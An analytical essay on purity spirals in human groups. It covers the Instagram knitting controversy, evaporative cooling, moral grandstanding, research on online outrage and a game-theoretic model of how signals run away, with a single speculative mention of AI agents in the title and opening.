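# Purity spirals: how groups compete their own norms to extremes, and whether alliances of AI agents could do the same

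## What is a purity spiral?

In a purity spiral, members of a group compete to appear the most devoted to a shared norm, and so keep raising what the group demands of everyone. Writers have used the term for quarrels in hobby groups, student unions and political parties, and for revolutions that turned on their own leaders. Each step in the spiral is an act of moral outbidding, in which a member takes a stricter position than the others to gain standing. The documented cases all involve people. Whether rival groups of AI agents (AI systems that act over many steps and can communicate with other systems) could do the same is speculative, and any answer has to start from how the process works among humans.

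### The knitters of Instagram

The journalist Gavin Haynes (2020) made a BBC radio documentary called *The Purity Spiral* and wrote an accompanying article. One of his two main cases was the community of knitters, pattern designers and wool dyers who talk and sell to one another on Instagram. The initial norm was that knitting should welcome people of every background, and there were good reasons for it. Knitters of colour told the Minnesota Daily that others often assumed they were inexperienced. Vice published first-hand accounts, including one from a yarn company employee who had received hate mail about mixed-race children.

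On 7 January 2019 Karen Templer, who ran an online craft shop, blogged about an upcoming trip to India. A friend's family had offered to take her there when she was a girl, and she wrote that this had been like "being offered a seat on a flight to Mars". The first comments were friendly. Then readers objected that the comparison treated Indians as aliens. Quillette's *A Witch-Hunt on Instagram* (2019) describes a commenter who had praised the post and came back three days later, ashamed of having missed the offence. It also describes an activist who warned white knitters that silence would make them "part of the problem". Templer apologised two days after her post, according to New America's *The Fuzzy, Tangled Politics of Knitting* (2019). The wool dyer Maria Tusken then posted a video calling Templer's treatment bullying. She lost thousands of followers, and other knitters called for a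 boycott of her business.

In July the criticism reached Nathan Taylor, the designer who had invented the hashtag #diversknitty to promote diversity in knitting. He published a poem asking people to stop attacking one another. Quillette's *Knitting's Infinity War, Part III* (2019) reports that hundreds of comments followed within hours, most of them hostile, and that his husband announced the next day that Taylor was in hospital. In a separate account, Isabel Hardman writes that critics called Taylor a white supremacist.

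A small knitting business then pulled Taylor's pattern from a book on the day the book was due at the printers. Its co-owner, Jen Arnall-Culliford, wrote in *Changing plans* that Taylor had hurt marginalised knitters and compromised their safety. She also apologised "unreservedly" for speaking briefly with him at a festival. (He had been in a confrontation with another vendor there, and published accounts of it contradict each other.) The offence in January had been a clumsy comparison, but by July even a short conversation with an offender called for a public apology. Haynes reports that even Ysolda Teague, one of the most prominent activists, apologised at length for an interview in which she had not sufficiently acknowledged the work of knitters of colour.

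This case is a good illustration but rather weak evidence. Haynes and Quillette both sided with the accused. Haynes approached more than 20 leading activists and none would comment, so his account of their motives is a guess. Arnall-Culliford's statement is one of the few first-hand documents from the other side, and it reads at least as much like conviction as strategy. The chronology is also less clear than Haynes suggests. He describes a cheerful hashtag that slowly turned strident until Templer's post caused a sudden escalation. Taylor says he first used the hashtag in July 2018, which fits, but the Minnesota Daily reports that it emerged after Templer's post. Perhaps it existed for months and only became popular in January, in which case there is less evidence for the slow escalation before the post than for the sudden one after it.

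### Where the term comes from

The entry *Purity spiral* on Kris Yotam's wiki wrongly credits a 2018 sociology book with coining the phrase. More than a year earlier, Matthew Sheffield (2016) wrote in *Rise of the alt-right* that the American right was "caught in a purity spiral", a vicious circle in which successive elites compete over who is the "true conservative". By his count, at least five or six waves of Republican candidates since the 1960s had denounced their predecessors as sellouts. Some of those predecessors, such as House Speaker Paul Ryan, had not changed their views, but the standard for being a true conservative had shifted.

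*The Rise of Victimhood Culture* (2018), by the sociologists Campbell and Manning, argues that a new moral culture has grown up on American campuses in which people gain status by showing that they are victims of oppression. Campbell and Manning say that competition for this status helps the culture spread but also produces purity spirals that make activists less effective. According to a review in UnHerd, they use the term to describe members competing for the moral high ground, sometimes by pushing others out and sometimes by denouncing themselves. One example in the book is a motion passed in 2016 by the LGBT campaign of Britain's National Union of Students. It abolished the place reserved on campus LGBT groups for gay men who are not transgender, on the grounds that they did not face oppression as gay men within that community. The book also quotes a graduate student, Frances Lee, who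 confessed to "performing activism more than doing activism".

In another review of the book, Skeptic's *Honor, Dignity, Victim* (2018), the sociologist Kevin McCaffree argues that members compete for more material rewards. They accuse one another of bigotry to look more deserving of support and resources than their peers.

Haynes widened the term, saying that a purity spiral occurs when a community fixes on a single value that has "no upper limit, and no single agreed interpretation". The value need not be victimhood or belong to the left, and he names neo-Nazi groups, with their ever finer grades of Aryan ancestry, as some of the clearest cases. Without an upper limit, a position stricter than the current strictest one is always possible, and without an agreed interpretation, nobody can show that the new position is a mistake. A chess club that prizes winning has neither problem, because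 the rules define a win and the ratings show who is ahead.

A purity spiral could start wherever a group holds a value with no upper limit and no agreed interpretation, but many groups hold such values without one starting. Kindness meets both conditions, for example, and most groups that value it do not tear themselves apart over it. A spiral also requires members to compete over the value. Haynes says that purity, unlike morality, is relative, and that "the game is always one of purer-than-thou".

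### What counts as one

So the test has two halves. The standard must rise, and it must rise because members gain by exceeding one another.

The first half of the definition rules out norms that are merely strict. A monastery may demand a lot of its members, but if a monk who keeps the rule this year will still be in good standing for doing the same in ten years, the monastery isn't in a purity spiral. The second half rules out standards that rise for some other reason. For example, a hospital may tighten its hand-washing rules because of what it learned from an outbreak, or a party may become stricter because its leader ordered it to.

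The same test separates purity spirals from some better-known group effects. Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in the 1970s, is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement, which leads to bad decisions. Members of a purity spiral instead want to outdo one another, so agreement is a problem for anyone who hopes to stand out. Group polarisation is closer to a purity spiral. When people who already lean one way discuss a question together, they tend to come out leaning further, and this can happen in a single conversation among strangers. Part of the shift comes from hearing new arguments for their own side, which involves no contest. Another part may come from wanting to compare well with the others, and a group that drifts for that reason is already some way towards a spiral.

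Virtue signalling, which UnHerd describes as making public statements intended to place oneself on a higher moral level, is one ingredient of a purity spiral. One person can do it once, or a whole street can do it for years by putting the same poster in every window. It becomes moral outbidding only when someone puts up a bigger poster and gains by it, and a spiral when the neighbours' smaller posters then start to count against them.

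The knitting case seems to meet the first half of this test fairly well, since conduct that passed without comment in January drew penalties by July. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Haynes gives a plausible account of how people gained: most of those involved ran small businesses under their own names, they mixed opinion and sales in the same posts, and a knitter who became a moral authority also became better known. But he measured none of this. Markus and Literat instead attribute the conflict in online crafting to the political polarisation that followed the American election of 2016, an outside force that would have split the community whether or not anyone gained by being strictest. Some knitters may also have listened to their colleagues of colour and changed their minds. Fear would explain many of the apologies as well as ambition does. Haynes says that after Taylor published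 his own account in September, Taylor received well over a thousand messages of support and recovered his lost income within two weeks, which suggests that many knitters had never shared the standard they had watched others enforce.

### The objection that it is only an insult

A sceptic can fairly call "purity spiral" a term of abuse presented as social science. It comes from journalism and from a book that McCaffree, a friendly reviewer, concedes "may at times seem polemical". Perrott (2019), in *Review of Campbell and Manning, The Rise of Victimhood Culture*, treats it as another name for the "Oppression Olympics", a phrase he calls derisive. People apply it to opponents or former friends, and Haynes recommends it as a weapon: "If you call its name, it flinches." Using the label this way lets people dismiss a complaint without answering it, even though the complaint may be sound. Knitters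 of colour, for example, could have been right about racism in yarn shops all along.

Hindsight also biases the choice of cases. Haynes admits that people tend to recognise the dynamic "only in its aftermath". The Conversation's *History tells us that ideological purity spirals rarely end well* applies the term to the Puritan and French Revolutions, centuries after the event. Anyone who collects cases by looking for movements that collapsed in mutual accusation will conclude that purity spirals end in collapse, because this method leaves out movements in which the same competition started and then died down.

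Both complaints are correct, but they are about how people have used the word. The mechanism itself can be tested. If members are outbidding one another, those who take stricter positions should gain something an outsider can count, such as followers, customers or votes. The group should start to penalize positions that were safe a year earlier. It should also grow stricter more slowly when nobody is watching, because members gain no standing from a display that nobody sees. A group that grows stricter while its strictest members gain nothing is not in a purity spiral.

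The test for a purity spiral is better without harm as a criterion, because including it would assume an answer to whether spirals damage groups, which is still disputed. Campbell and Manning hold that spirals weaken the movements that have them, but Perrott, who is sympathetic to their book, sees no clear evidence that the movement in question had lost strength overall.

### Four ideas from the theory of signals

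Haynes used a term from game theory, writing that objecting to something had become "always a dominant strategy" among the knitters, meaning the best choice whatever anyone else does. That is too strong, since many of Taylor's followers sent him encouragement instead. Four terms are needed to say more exactly who gains from a display and when, which an ordinary office can illustrate.

Suppose that half the staff are keen on the work and half are indifferent, and that the manager cannot tell which are which. An employee gains 4 points if she is sure he is keen, 2 if she thinks the odds are even, and none if she is sure he is indifferent. For each hour he stays late, a keen employee loses 1 point and an indifferent one loses 3, because he minds staying more.

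Staying late is then a costly signal, a display that shows a hidden quality because it is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. If staying late were equally hard for everyone, however hard that was, the manager would learn nothing from it.

Suppose keen employees customarily stay two hours late. Each loses 2 points by staying and gains 4. An indifferent employee would lose 6 points for the same gain, so he goes home. This is a separating equilibrium, a state in which only some members send the signal, so observers can tell who is keen. It is stable because nobody would do better by switching.

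If the custom is instead to stay half an hour late, the effort is small enough that everyone stays, and the manager again thinks each of them is as likely to be keen as indifferent. The keen end up with 1.5 points and the indifferent with 0.5. If they had all gone home on time, she would have thought the same of them, and each would have kept the full 2 points. This is universal signalling, in which every member sends the signal, so it no longer distinguishes anyone. Haynes mentions knitters who posted photographs of the anti-racist books they were reading, a moral display that, like staying the half hour, takes so little effort that almost anyone can do it.

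The last term, evolutionarily stable strategy, comes from biology. It means a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone has adopted it. Newcomers who behave differently must do worse against the established population than its own members do. If they do equally well, the established type must do better against the newcomers than the newcomers do against one another. Staying an extra half hour passes this test against going home on time, as long as the manager assumes that anyone who goes home on time is indifferent, because that person's payoff then drops to zero. The habit therefore persists even though everyone would be better off without it.

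It fails the test, however, if people are free to stay longer. A keen employee can then stay two hours, which no indifferent colleague would think worthwhile. This convinces the manager that he is keen and leaves him with 2 points instead of 1.5. He could not do this if the building were locked at half past five. The example shows, on a small scale, the effect of Haynes's missing upper limit. But on these numbers the escalation also ends at two hours, because the indifferent go home and a third hour would lose the keen another point without changing the manager's beliefs. Signalling alone separates the keen from the indifferent and then stops escalating, so a spiral needs something else that keeps raising the level of display required for the reward.

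## How does competition for standing raise a group's standard?

In the office example, escalation stopped once the manager knew who was keen. In a group that prizes devotion, members may care more about who is most devoted, which depends on what everyone else is doing and who is still in the group.

### Signalling races and departures

Oliver Habryka's *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023) describes step by step how such a contest could run out of control. EAs are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The rationalists are a related community, centred on the website LessWrong, that tries to improve how people reason. Habryka, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted to explain why some groups connected with these communities had behaved so recklessly. His cases include the cryptocurrency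 exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, stole billions of dollars from customers; Leverage Research, an organisation that critics liken to a cult; and a small circle around a blogger known as Ziz, some of whose members are accused of violent crimes.

A fairly normal group starts with a demanding standard that no single member controls, such as devotion to God or helping as many people as possible. Members who seem to live up to the standard gain respect, and the group decides who belongs by a vague consensus about who is living up to it. At first this is harmless, and it may even bring out the best in people. But when members feel insecure about their place, or all want a share of something scarce, each has a reason to show more devotion than before, often through great personal sacrifice. Members who don't want to make that sacrifice leave. Those who remain are more devoted on average,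 so a display that used to look impressive now looks ordinary, and the contest continues from a higher level.

The departure of the moderates is called evaporative cooling. The people with the most doubts leave, so the average doubt among those who remain falls, just as coffee cools when its fastest molecules escape and leave behind those with less energy. Habryka credits the idea to essays on cults that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, wrote more than ten years earlier.

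Habryka also explains why intelligent members don't refuse to enforce a silly standard. He writes that "the group standard is what everyone else believes the group standard is", so a nervous member does whatever the others are likely to recognise as devotion, whether or not it makes sense on reflection. A LessWrong commenter on *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* points out that if a group's leaders are anxious, members can show commitment by being anxious too, and a calm person then seems not to be taking things seriously.

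Habryka puts no more than 50% probability on the whole hypothesis as an explanation of these cases. That seems about right or even a little generous, because his evidence is informal. He says the account fits what he knows of FTX and the circle around Ziz, and that in the cults he has read about, the least secure members tended to go furthest. But he chose groups that had already gone wrong, and he didn't measure their members' insecurity or their displays.

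Some critics on LessWrong argue that sincere belief, rather than a desire to fit in, drives people to extremes. They point out that many people go to church for the company rather than the religion, and that these people rarely do anything extreme. Bankman-Fried had said in interviews that one should keep accepting double-or-nothing bets, and someone who really believes this may gamble with other people's money without any pressure from friends. Others replied that the fraud was a terrible bet even on those terms, so the theory may have been an excuse. Evidence of how people behave in private would help settle the disagreement, since conviction shouldn't depend on an audience.

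Other commenters doubt the cases themselves. One calls FTX an ordinary financial crime that needs no special explanation, and another finds Habryka's account of its frequent purges too vague to check. A third suspects that some people are always looking for something to go crazy about, and that a community which discusses the end of the world will attract them. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that most members of dysfunctional rationalist groups were in precarious positions, for example unemployed, traumatised or struggling to pay rent, as Habryka's insecurity step predicts. It also reports that the community's founding essays appeal more to people with serious problems, which gives the third commenter some support, since the insecure may have been overrepresented from the start. Some research groups stayed basically normal, according to Asterisk. Comparing how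 secure people felt in those groups and in the ones that spiralled would be a better test than looking at the failures alone.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal offered a rival explanation. Titotal argued that the community has many of the ingredients of a cult, such as costly donations, jargon, isolation from outsiders and belief in an approaching apocalypse. An unethical leader can then enforce conformity in a shared house or small company, where leaving means losing one's home or income. Habryka replied that nearly all religions have rituals and jargon, as does academia, so these can't be what drives people to extremes. He has a point about jargon, but titotal's remark about homes and incomes is harder to dismiss. It also fits Habryka's own account, since dependence makes people insecure. The two explanations differ mainly over the leader's role, since a group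 that becomes stricter on a leader's orders isn't in a purity spiral.

### A worked example of evaporative cooling

Departures can raise a group's standard without any other part of the process, as in this invented example. Suppose a group has ten members. The least devoted will tolerate a standard of up to 1, the next up to 2, and so on up to 10. Each round, the group sets its standard at 60% of the average tolerance of its remaining members, and anyone who can't tolerate that standard leaves. The average starts at 5.5, so the first standard is 3.3 and the three least devoted members leave. The average of the other seven is 7, which raises the standard to 4.2, and a fourth member leaves.

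| Round | Asks for 60% of the average | Asks for 80% | Asks for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard 3.3, 7 stay | Standard 4.4, 6 stay | Standard 5.5, 5 stay |
| 2 | Standard 4.2, 6 stay | Standard 6.0, 5 stay | Standard 8.0, 3 stay |
| 3 | Standard 4.5, 6 stay | Standard 6.4, 4 stay | Standard 9.0, 2 stay |
| 4 | Stopped | Standard 6.8, 4 stay | Standard 9.5, 1 stays |
| 5 | Stopped | Stopped | Standard 10, 1 stays |

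At 60% the process stops with six members and a standard of 4.5. At 80% it stops with four members and a standard of 6.8, and at 100% it continues until one member remains.

The standard rises in every column as moderates leave, but whether the group survives depends on how much it asks of its average member. If *s* is the share of the average member's tolerance that the group demands, and *m* is the tolerance of the least devoted person left, the average tolerance is (*m* + 10)/2 and the standard is *s*(*m* + 10)/2. Departures stop once the standard is no greater than *m*, which requires *m* to be at least 10*s*/(2 − *s*). That is about 4.3 for a share of 60%, 6.7 for 80% and 10 for 100%. Departures also magnify small differences between groups, as the standards of the 60% and 80% groups start 1.1 apart and end 2.3 apart.

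Nobody in the example became more devoted. The member who would tolerate a cost of 10 at the end would have tolerated it at the start. The average in the 80% group rose from 5.5 to 8.5 only because six people left, though an outsider who surveyed the group before and after might conclude that its members had radicalised one another. Nobody outbid anyone either, because the share never changed. Evaporative cooling by itself therefore raises the standard without the competition that defines a purity spiral.

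Competition can raise the standard by pushing up the share. Suppose the 60% group has settled at six members, who then start outdoing one another until the group requires 80%. Two more leave and the standard climbs to 6.8. If the rivalry later fades and the share returns to 60%, the standard falls only to 5.1, because the remaining four members average 8.5. On these assumptions, even a brief contest leaves the group stricter than it was before, unless the two who left come back.

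### Moral grandstanding

In *Moral Grandstanding*, the philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2016) describe what outbidding sounds like in conversation, which Habryka says little about. In their account, someone grandstands when she says something about a public moral question to make others think well of her morally. She may believe every word and have other motives too, but she must want recognition enough that she would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of her.

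Grandstanding takes several forms. People pile on, repeating what others have said to be seen on the right side. They show excessive outrage, or declare their view too obvious to need defending. They also "trump up", finding a moral problem where there is none, and "ramp up", making stronger and stronger claims about the matter under discussion.

Tosi and Warmke illustrate ramping up with three people discussing a senator. Ann says the senator behaved wrongly and should face public censure. Biff replies that anyone who really cared about justice would try to remove the senator from office. Cal, after mentioning his long fight for social justice, suggests criminal charges, though nobody has learned anything new about what the senator did.

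Tosi and Warmke explain the exchange by social comparison, people's tendency to judge themselves against those around them. Biff may think he is more committed to justice than most people. Before Ann spoke, he might have been content with censure. Once she has proposed it, supporting it would make him only average, so he has to go further to keep the place he thought he had. Ann may then go further too. Tosi and Warmke call the result "a sort of moral arms race".

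If Ann, Biff and Cal each want to be stricter than the average of the three, they can't all succeed at once. At least one of them always has a reason to become stricter, until the drawbacks of going further outweigh the standing gained. The office example lacked this continuing incentive. Piling on may help to start this competition. Once everyone has endorsed the petition, endorsing it no longer distinguishes anyone, so a member who wants to stand out has to propose something stronger. Trumping up also raises the standard, by adding new offences. But a charge is trumped up only if it is unsound, and whether it is sound is often what people are arguing about.

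Grandstanding is also hard to identify, because two people can say the same sentence with different motives. *Moral grandstanding and the norms of moral discourse*, a reply to Tosi and Warmke, recommends answering what people say instead of guessing why they said it. This is good advice for participants, and a researcher can also avoid guessing by counting the followers that Cal gained and Ann lost.

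Some writers think public moral display does more good than this account suggests. Tosi and Warmke admit that a grandstander can inspire followers, create pressure for reform or give a divided group a position to rally around. Quillette's *Worry About Piety Contests, Not Virtue Signalling* (2017) goes further and argues that genuine virtue has to begin as posturing. People first act on high ideals because others reward them for it, and only later, through habit, come to care about the ideals. A LessWrong commenter replying to Habryka makes a similar point about effective altruism: the forces he describes also lead people to do anything good at all. On this view, groups should make sure that members earn respect for displays that closely track the good they actually do.

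The essay in Quillette warns about "piety contests", in which a community judges statements only by how well they reflect one sacred value and punishes the losers. That value then overrides everything else, including truth. The essay's example is the competition among Americans in the early 2000s to condemn terrorists most harshly, which led people to call them cowards.

These replies are persuasive that competition isn't always harmful. Biff may be right that the senator should go, and a group whose members compete to give more to the poor may do a lot of good. But the replies don't dispute that competition raises the standard. Evan Westra's review of Tosi and Warmke's later book, *Grandstanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is a more direct challenge. Westra finds their thesis appealing but isn't convinced that grandstanding is a significant cause of the hostility and polarisation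 they want to explain. That is an empirical question, which an invented example like that of Ann, Biff and Cal can't settle.

### Whether reward teaches people to escalate

The best evidence that rewards change moral displays comes from Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about the fight over Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

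Brady and colleagues tested whether the likes and shares a user received for expressing outrage one day predicted how much outrage he expressed the next day he tweeted. They adjusted for how often he tweeted, how many followers he had, and how much outrage he had posted in the past week, among other things. They estimated that if feedback for outrage doubled, say from five likes and shares to ten, outrage would rise by 2–3% the next day. The effect is small, although they note that it could add up over time and across a network. Outrage also rose after users received more feedback than their recent average. This suggests that feedback would keep increasing someone's outrage only if each new display received more than he had come to expect.

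Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each to test whether likes caused the outrage, which tweet histories can't show. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network. Then they chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people chose them more and more often. In the second experiment, participants earned more likes for whichever kind of tweet was normal in their network, and those in neutral networks learned to post neutral tweets, so an audience can apparently teach restraint as well.

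Members may also simply copy one another. In the first experiment, people who had just scrolled through a mostly outraged feed preferred the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one on their very first choice, before they had received a single like. On the real Twitter, users surrounded by more ideologically extreme accounts expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own views, but feedback affected them less. Once outrage is normal in a group, conformity may be enough to keep it there, with little further contest. (Outraged people may also choose extreme company, as Brady and colleagues acknowledge.)

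This study is fairly convincing about individuals, but it offers little evidence about a group's standard. The program recorded whether a tweet contained outrage but not how strict its position was, so a user who demanded the same censure ten times would count as more outraged, while Cal's move from censure to criminal charges might not register. Brady and colleagues also did not test whether one person's outrage made another person's milder post less acceptable, which has to happen for a standard to rise. In the experiments, they set the rewards themselves, and no participant could lose standing because someone else had gone further.

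In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019) surveyed people directly about their motives, in six US studies with nearly 6,800 participants in total. They measured two ways of seeking status through moral talk: winning admiration (prestige) and shaming or subduing opponents (dominance). People who reported more of these motives also tended to have status-seeking personalities and more moral and political conflict in their daily lives. Warmke and Tosi helped conduct the research, so it wasn't an independent test of their idea. The Charles Koch Foundation funded all six studies but had no role in designing them.

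A more recent survey, by the political scientist Sebastian Jungkunz, covered 8,420 adults in Germany, France, Greece and Hungary. Petrova (2026), in *Young men use moral outrage to claim status in political debates*, reports that the wish for prestige was common across ages, sexes and parties, while men aged 18 to 35 scored highest on dominance. Which party people supported made little difference, but people with more radical views, on the left or the right, reported more of both motives than moderates did. One would expect this if competition for standing pushes people to extremes, but also if people with extreme views enjoy this kind of argument more.

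The questions are also fairly imprecise. A sincere person could agree with one of the prestige items, "I want to be on the right side of history about moral/political issues". Both surveys measured individuals, so they can't show whether any group became stricter. A group full of people who crave admiration could keep the same standard for years if its members admire patience or good humour.

Another Twitter study comes closer to linking individual displays to what a group seems to expect. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had been when they wrote their political tweets, and asked others to judge the same tweets. Observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. According to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral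 outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023), the research involved 333 writers and 650 observers, and there was no such error for happiness. If members of a group make the same mistake, each will think the others are angrier than they are, and someone who only wants to match them will overshoot. The next person may then misread that display too. A standard could rise this way without anyone trying to be the most devoted, although the study did not follow a group to see whether the error builds up.

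## Why would everyone pay for a signal that no longer distinguishes anyone?

Some groups expect every member to make the same burdensome display. All the recruits go through the same hazing, for instance, or a whole population joins in the same ruinous sacrifice during a war. This is puzzling, because observers learn nothing from a display that everyone makes. They should stop paying attention to it, and then members should stop making it.

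One answer is that people who send the signal can gain by attacking those who don't, and these attacks drive everyone else to send it too.

### Why some people should opt out

This answer builds on a model that Gintis, Smith and Bowles published in 2001 to explain why people help a group when the direct benefit to them doesn't justify the effort. In the model, helping the group shows that the helper has a hidden quality, and observers respond in a way that can benefit both the helper and themselves. The players don't interact repeatedly, so nobody helps in the hope of a returned favour.

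*Runaway signals* (Lie-Panis and Dessalles, 2023) adapted this model to displays of commitment. Lie-Panis's doctoral thesis, *Models of reputation-based cooperation* (2023), reprints the article with its proofs. The game takes place in a large group whose members differ in their commitment, *q*, which runs from 0 to 1. Each member knows only her own.

Suppose the display is a one-day fast. The hardship of fasting for a member is *c*₁(*q*), which is smaller the more committed she is. With a little effort, the other members can watch who fasts, and each then picks one person to follow as an ally or supporter. Each follower is worth *s* to the person followed. Followers do better with a committed leader, so they have a reason to choose someone who fasts.

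If a share *x* of the group fasts, and everyone follows someone who does, each person who fasts has 1/*x* followers on average. That is ten followers, worth 10*s*, when a tenth of the group fasts, but only one when everyone does. More people join as long as the followers are worth more to them than the burden of fasting, so the process stops at the member for whom *c*₁(*q*) = *s*/*x*. Anyone less committed stays out.

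Suppose that a follower is worth 1 and that fasting is a burden of 2 for the least committed member and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only slightly less for nearly everyone else. Half the group then fasts, because at that point each person fasting has two followers. This is a separating equilibrium, so observers learn something from who fasts.

The model has no equilibrium in which everyone fasts. If the burden of fasting were less than *s* even for the least committed member, everyone would want to fast. Observers would then learn nothing by watching, and since watching takes effort, they would stop. They would follow people at random, so nobody would gain anything by fasting.

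### How outrage changes the calculation

Lie-Panis and Dessalles then let members who fast express outrage at members who don't. They treat this outrage as a second-order signal, a display about other people's displays. Someone who denounces a neighbour for eating in secret also tells everyone that she is fasting. Lie-Panis and Dessalles call the result the signal runaway game.

An accuser who expresses outrage loses *c*₂, mostly because the target may retaliate. Her outrage raises the probability that any given observer notices that she herself fasts from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The target loses *h*, which represents damage to his reputation or something more material.

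If everyone else who fasts also expresses outrage, a member who fasts quietly is harder to notice than her rivals and loses a fraction (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*p*₂ of her followers. Her followers would have been worth at least *s*, so outrage is certain to pay if it costs less than *s*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*p*₂. Say that observers notice a quiet member half the time and an outraged one 80% of the time. The limit is then 0.375, and an outrage cost of 0.3 is low enough. (Outrage doesn't win the accusers any extra followers on average, since they all become more noticeable together. Each does it to keep up.)

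The people who eat now have a new problem. Each accuser picks one target, so if a share *x* of the group is making accusations, each person who eats receives *x*/(1 − *x*) of them on average. When half the group fasts, that is one accusation each, and when 90% fast it is nine. Fasting therefore brings followers and also protects a member from attack. The total gain is

*s*/*x* + *hx*/(1 − *x*).

As more people fast, the value of followers falls but the value of protection rises, very steeply when nearly everyone is fasting. The table shows the gain for two levels of harm when a follower is worth 1. The least committed member would give up 2.3 in all, 2 for the fast and 0.3 for the outrage.

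| Share who fast | Followers per person who fasts | Accusations per person who eats | Gain from fasting if *h* = 0.4 | Gain from fasting if *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.00 | 0.25 | 5.10 | 5.13 |
| 40% | 2.50 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 2.83 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.27 | 2.42 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 9.00 | 4.71 | 5.61 |

If a target loses 0.5 per accusation, the gain is above 2.3 in every row, so even the least committed member would always rather fast than eat. If the loss is 0.4, the gain dips just below 2.3 when between 56% and 67% of the group fasts. A group that starts with nobody fasting will climb to 56% and stop there, only a little above the half who would have fasted without any outrage. But if some outside event pushed the share past 67%, everyone else would start fasting too.

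The general condition comes from finding the lowest point of the gain. The formula can also be written as *s*/*x* + *h*/(1 − *x*) − *h*. Raising *x* shrinks the first term and increases the second, and the two changes cancel when *s*/*x*² = *h*/(1 − *x*)², which happens at *x* = √*s*/(√*s* + √*h*). Putting this value back into the formula gives a minimum gain of *s* + 2√(*hs*). So outrage is certain to destroy the separating equilibrium if

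*c*₁(0) + *c*₂ < *s* + 2√(*hs*),

where *c*₁(0) is the cost of the display to the least committed member. With *h* = 0.4 the right-hand side is 2.26, and with *h* = 0.5 it is 2.41.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that the person deciding whether to join always faces the highest burden. In a more varied group she usually doesn't. If commitment were spread evenly and the burden of fasting fell steadily from 2 for the least committed to 1 for the most committed, a harm of about 0.25 would be enough.

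One of the article's graphs is meant to show the separating equilibrium disappearing, but the values in its caption (*s* = 1, *c*₁(0) = 3, *c*₂ = 0.1 and *h* = 0.1) don't fit the article's own theory. They give a total cost of 3.1 and a minimum gain of only 1.63. Allowing for the variety of members in the graph doesn't help, because when half of them signal, the next person would face a cost of 2.6 for a gain of 2.1. The harm would have to be about 0.7 for the graph to fit. An earlier preprint, *Runaway signals* (Lie-Panis and Dessalles, 2022), has the same problem with somewhat different values. The error is probably a slip in the caption, and it doesn't affect the derivation.

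### Why the fast continues once everyone keeps it

Outrage can push everyone into fasting, but this alone doesn't make universal fasting stable. Once everyone fasts, observers stop watching, as before. Accusers then can't gain followers by being noticed, and they have nobody left to accuse. Lie-Panis and Dessalles acknowledge that their main result at this stage is negative, since outrage can destroy the honest signal without putting anything stable in its place.

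They get a stable outcome by also assuming that accusers who can't find anyone clearly eating turn on someone whose behaviour they haven't seen. Similarly, the knitters who were warned against staying silent could become targets simply because nobody had heard them say the right thing.

Under this assumption a member expresses outrage mainly to avoid becoming a target herself. If everyone fasts and everyone makes accusations, each person receives one accusation on average and loses *h*. On the numbers above, 20% of observers fail to notice an outraged member's fast and 50% fail to notice a quiet member's. The quiet member is therefore two and a half times as likely to be accused. She saves the cost of outrage but loses an extra 1.5*h*. In general, universal signalling is stable if

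*c*₂ < (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*h*/(1 − *p*₂).

With *h* = 0.5 the limit is 0.75, well above the 0.3 that outrage costs.

The hardship of fasting doesn't appear in this condition. Anyone who stops fasting becomes the only clear offender, so everyone who notices will pick him to accuse. The model assumes an infinitely large group, in which his loss would be infinite. In a group of 200, about 100 people would notice and he would lose about 50 points, so he would keep fasting even if the hardship took far more than 2 points from him. Perhaps the hundredth accusation hurts less than the first, but the advantage of conforming would still be large.

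Almost everyone would be better off if the group gave up the fast. The least committed member has one follower on average, worth 1 point, but she loses 2 points to the fast, 0.3 to her outrage and 0.5 to the accusation she receives, which leaves her with −1.8. If nobody fasted or accused anyone, she would still have one follower on average and keep the full point. The followers are worse off too, because they can no longer tell who is committed.

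Groups also enter this state much more easily than they leave it. If a crisis makes people less forgiving and raises the harm from 0.4 to 0.5, everyone in the group that had settled at 56% ends up fasting. They all continue after the crisis, when the harm returns to 0.4, because universal fasting is stable at any harm above 0.2. Lie-Panis and Dessalles suggest that wartime might give groups this kind of push, since people then care more about commitment than about other qualities.

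### How far the standard climbs

Up to this point the standard has spread to more people but hasn't risen. It rises because once everyone fasts, the most committed members no longer stand out. One of them can stand out again by fasting for two days, and she can advertise this by denouncing people who fast for only one.

The same calculation then applies to the extra cost of the second day. Everyone moves up if

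Δ*c*₁(0) + Δ*c*₂ < *s* + 2√(*hs*),

where Δ*c*₁(0) is what the new level adds to the least committed member's costs, and Δ*c*₂ is any extra cost of expressing outrage at that level. The right-hand side hasn't changed. If every new level adds the same amount and the first step was worth taking, the next one is too, and the escalation never ends.

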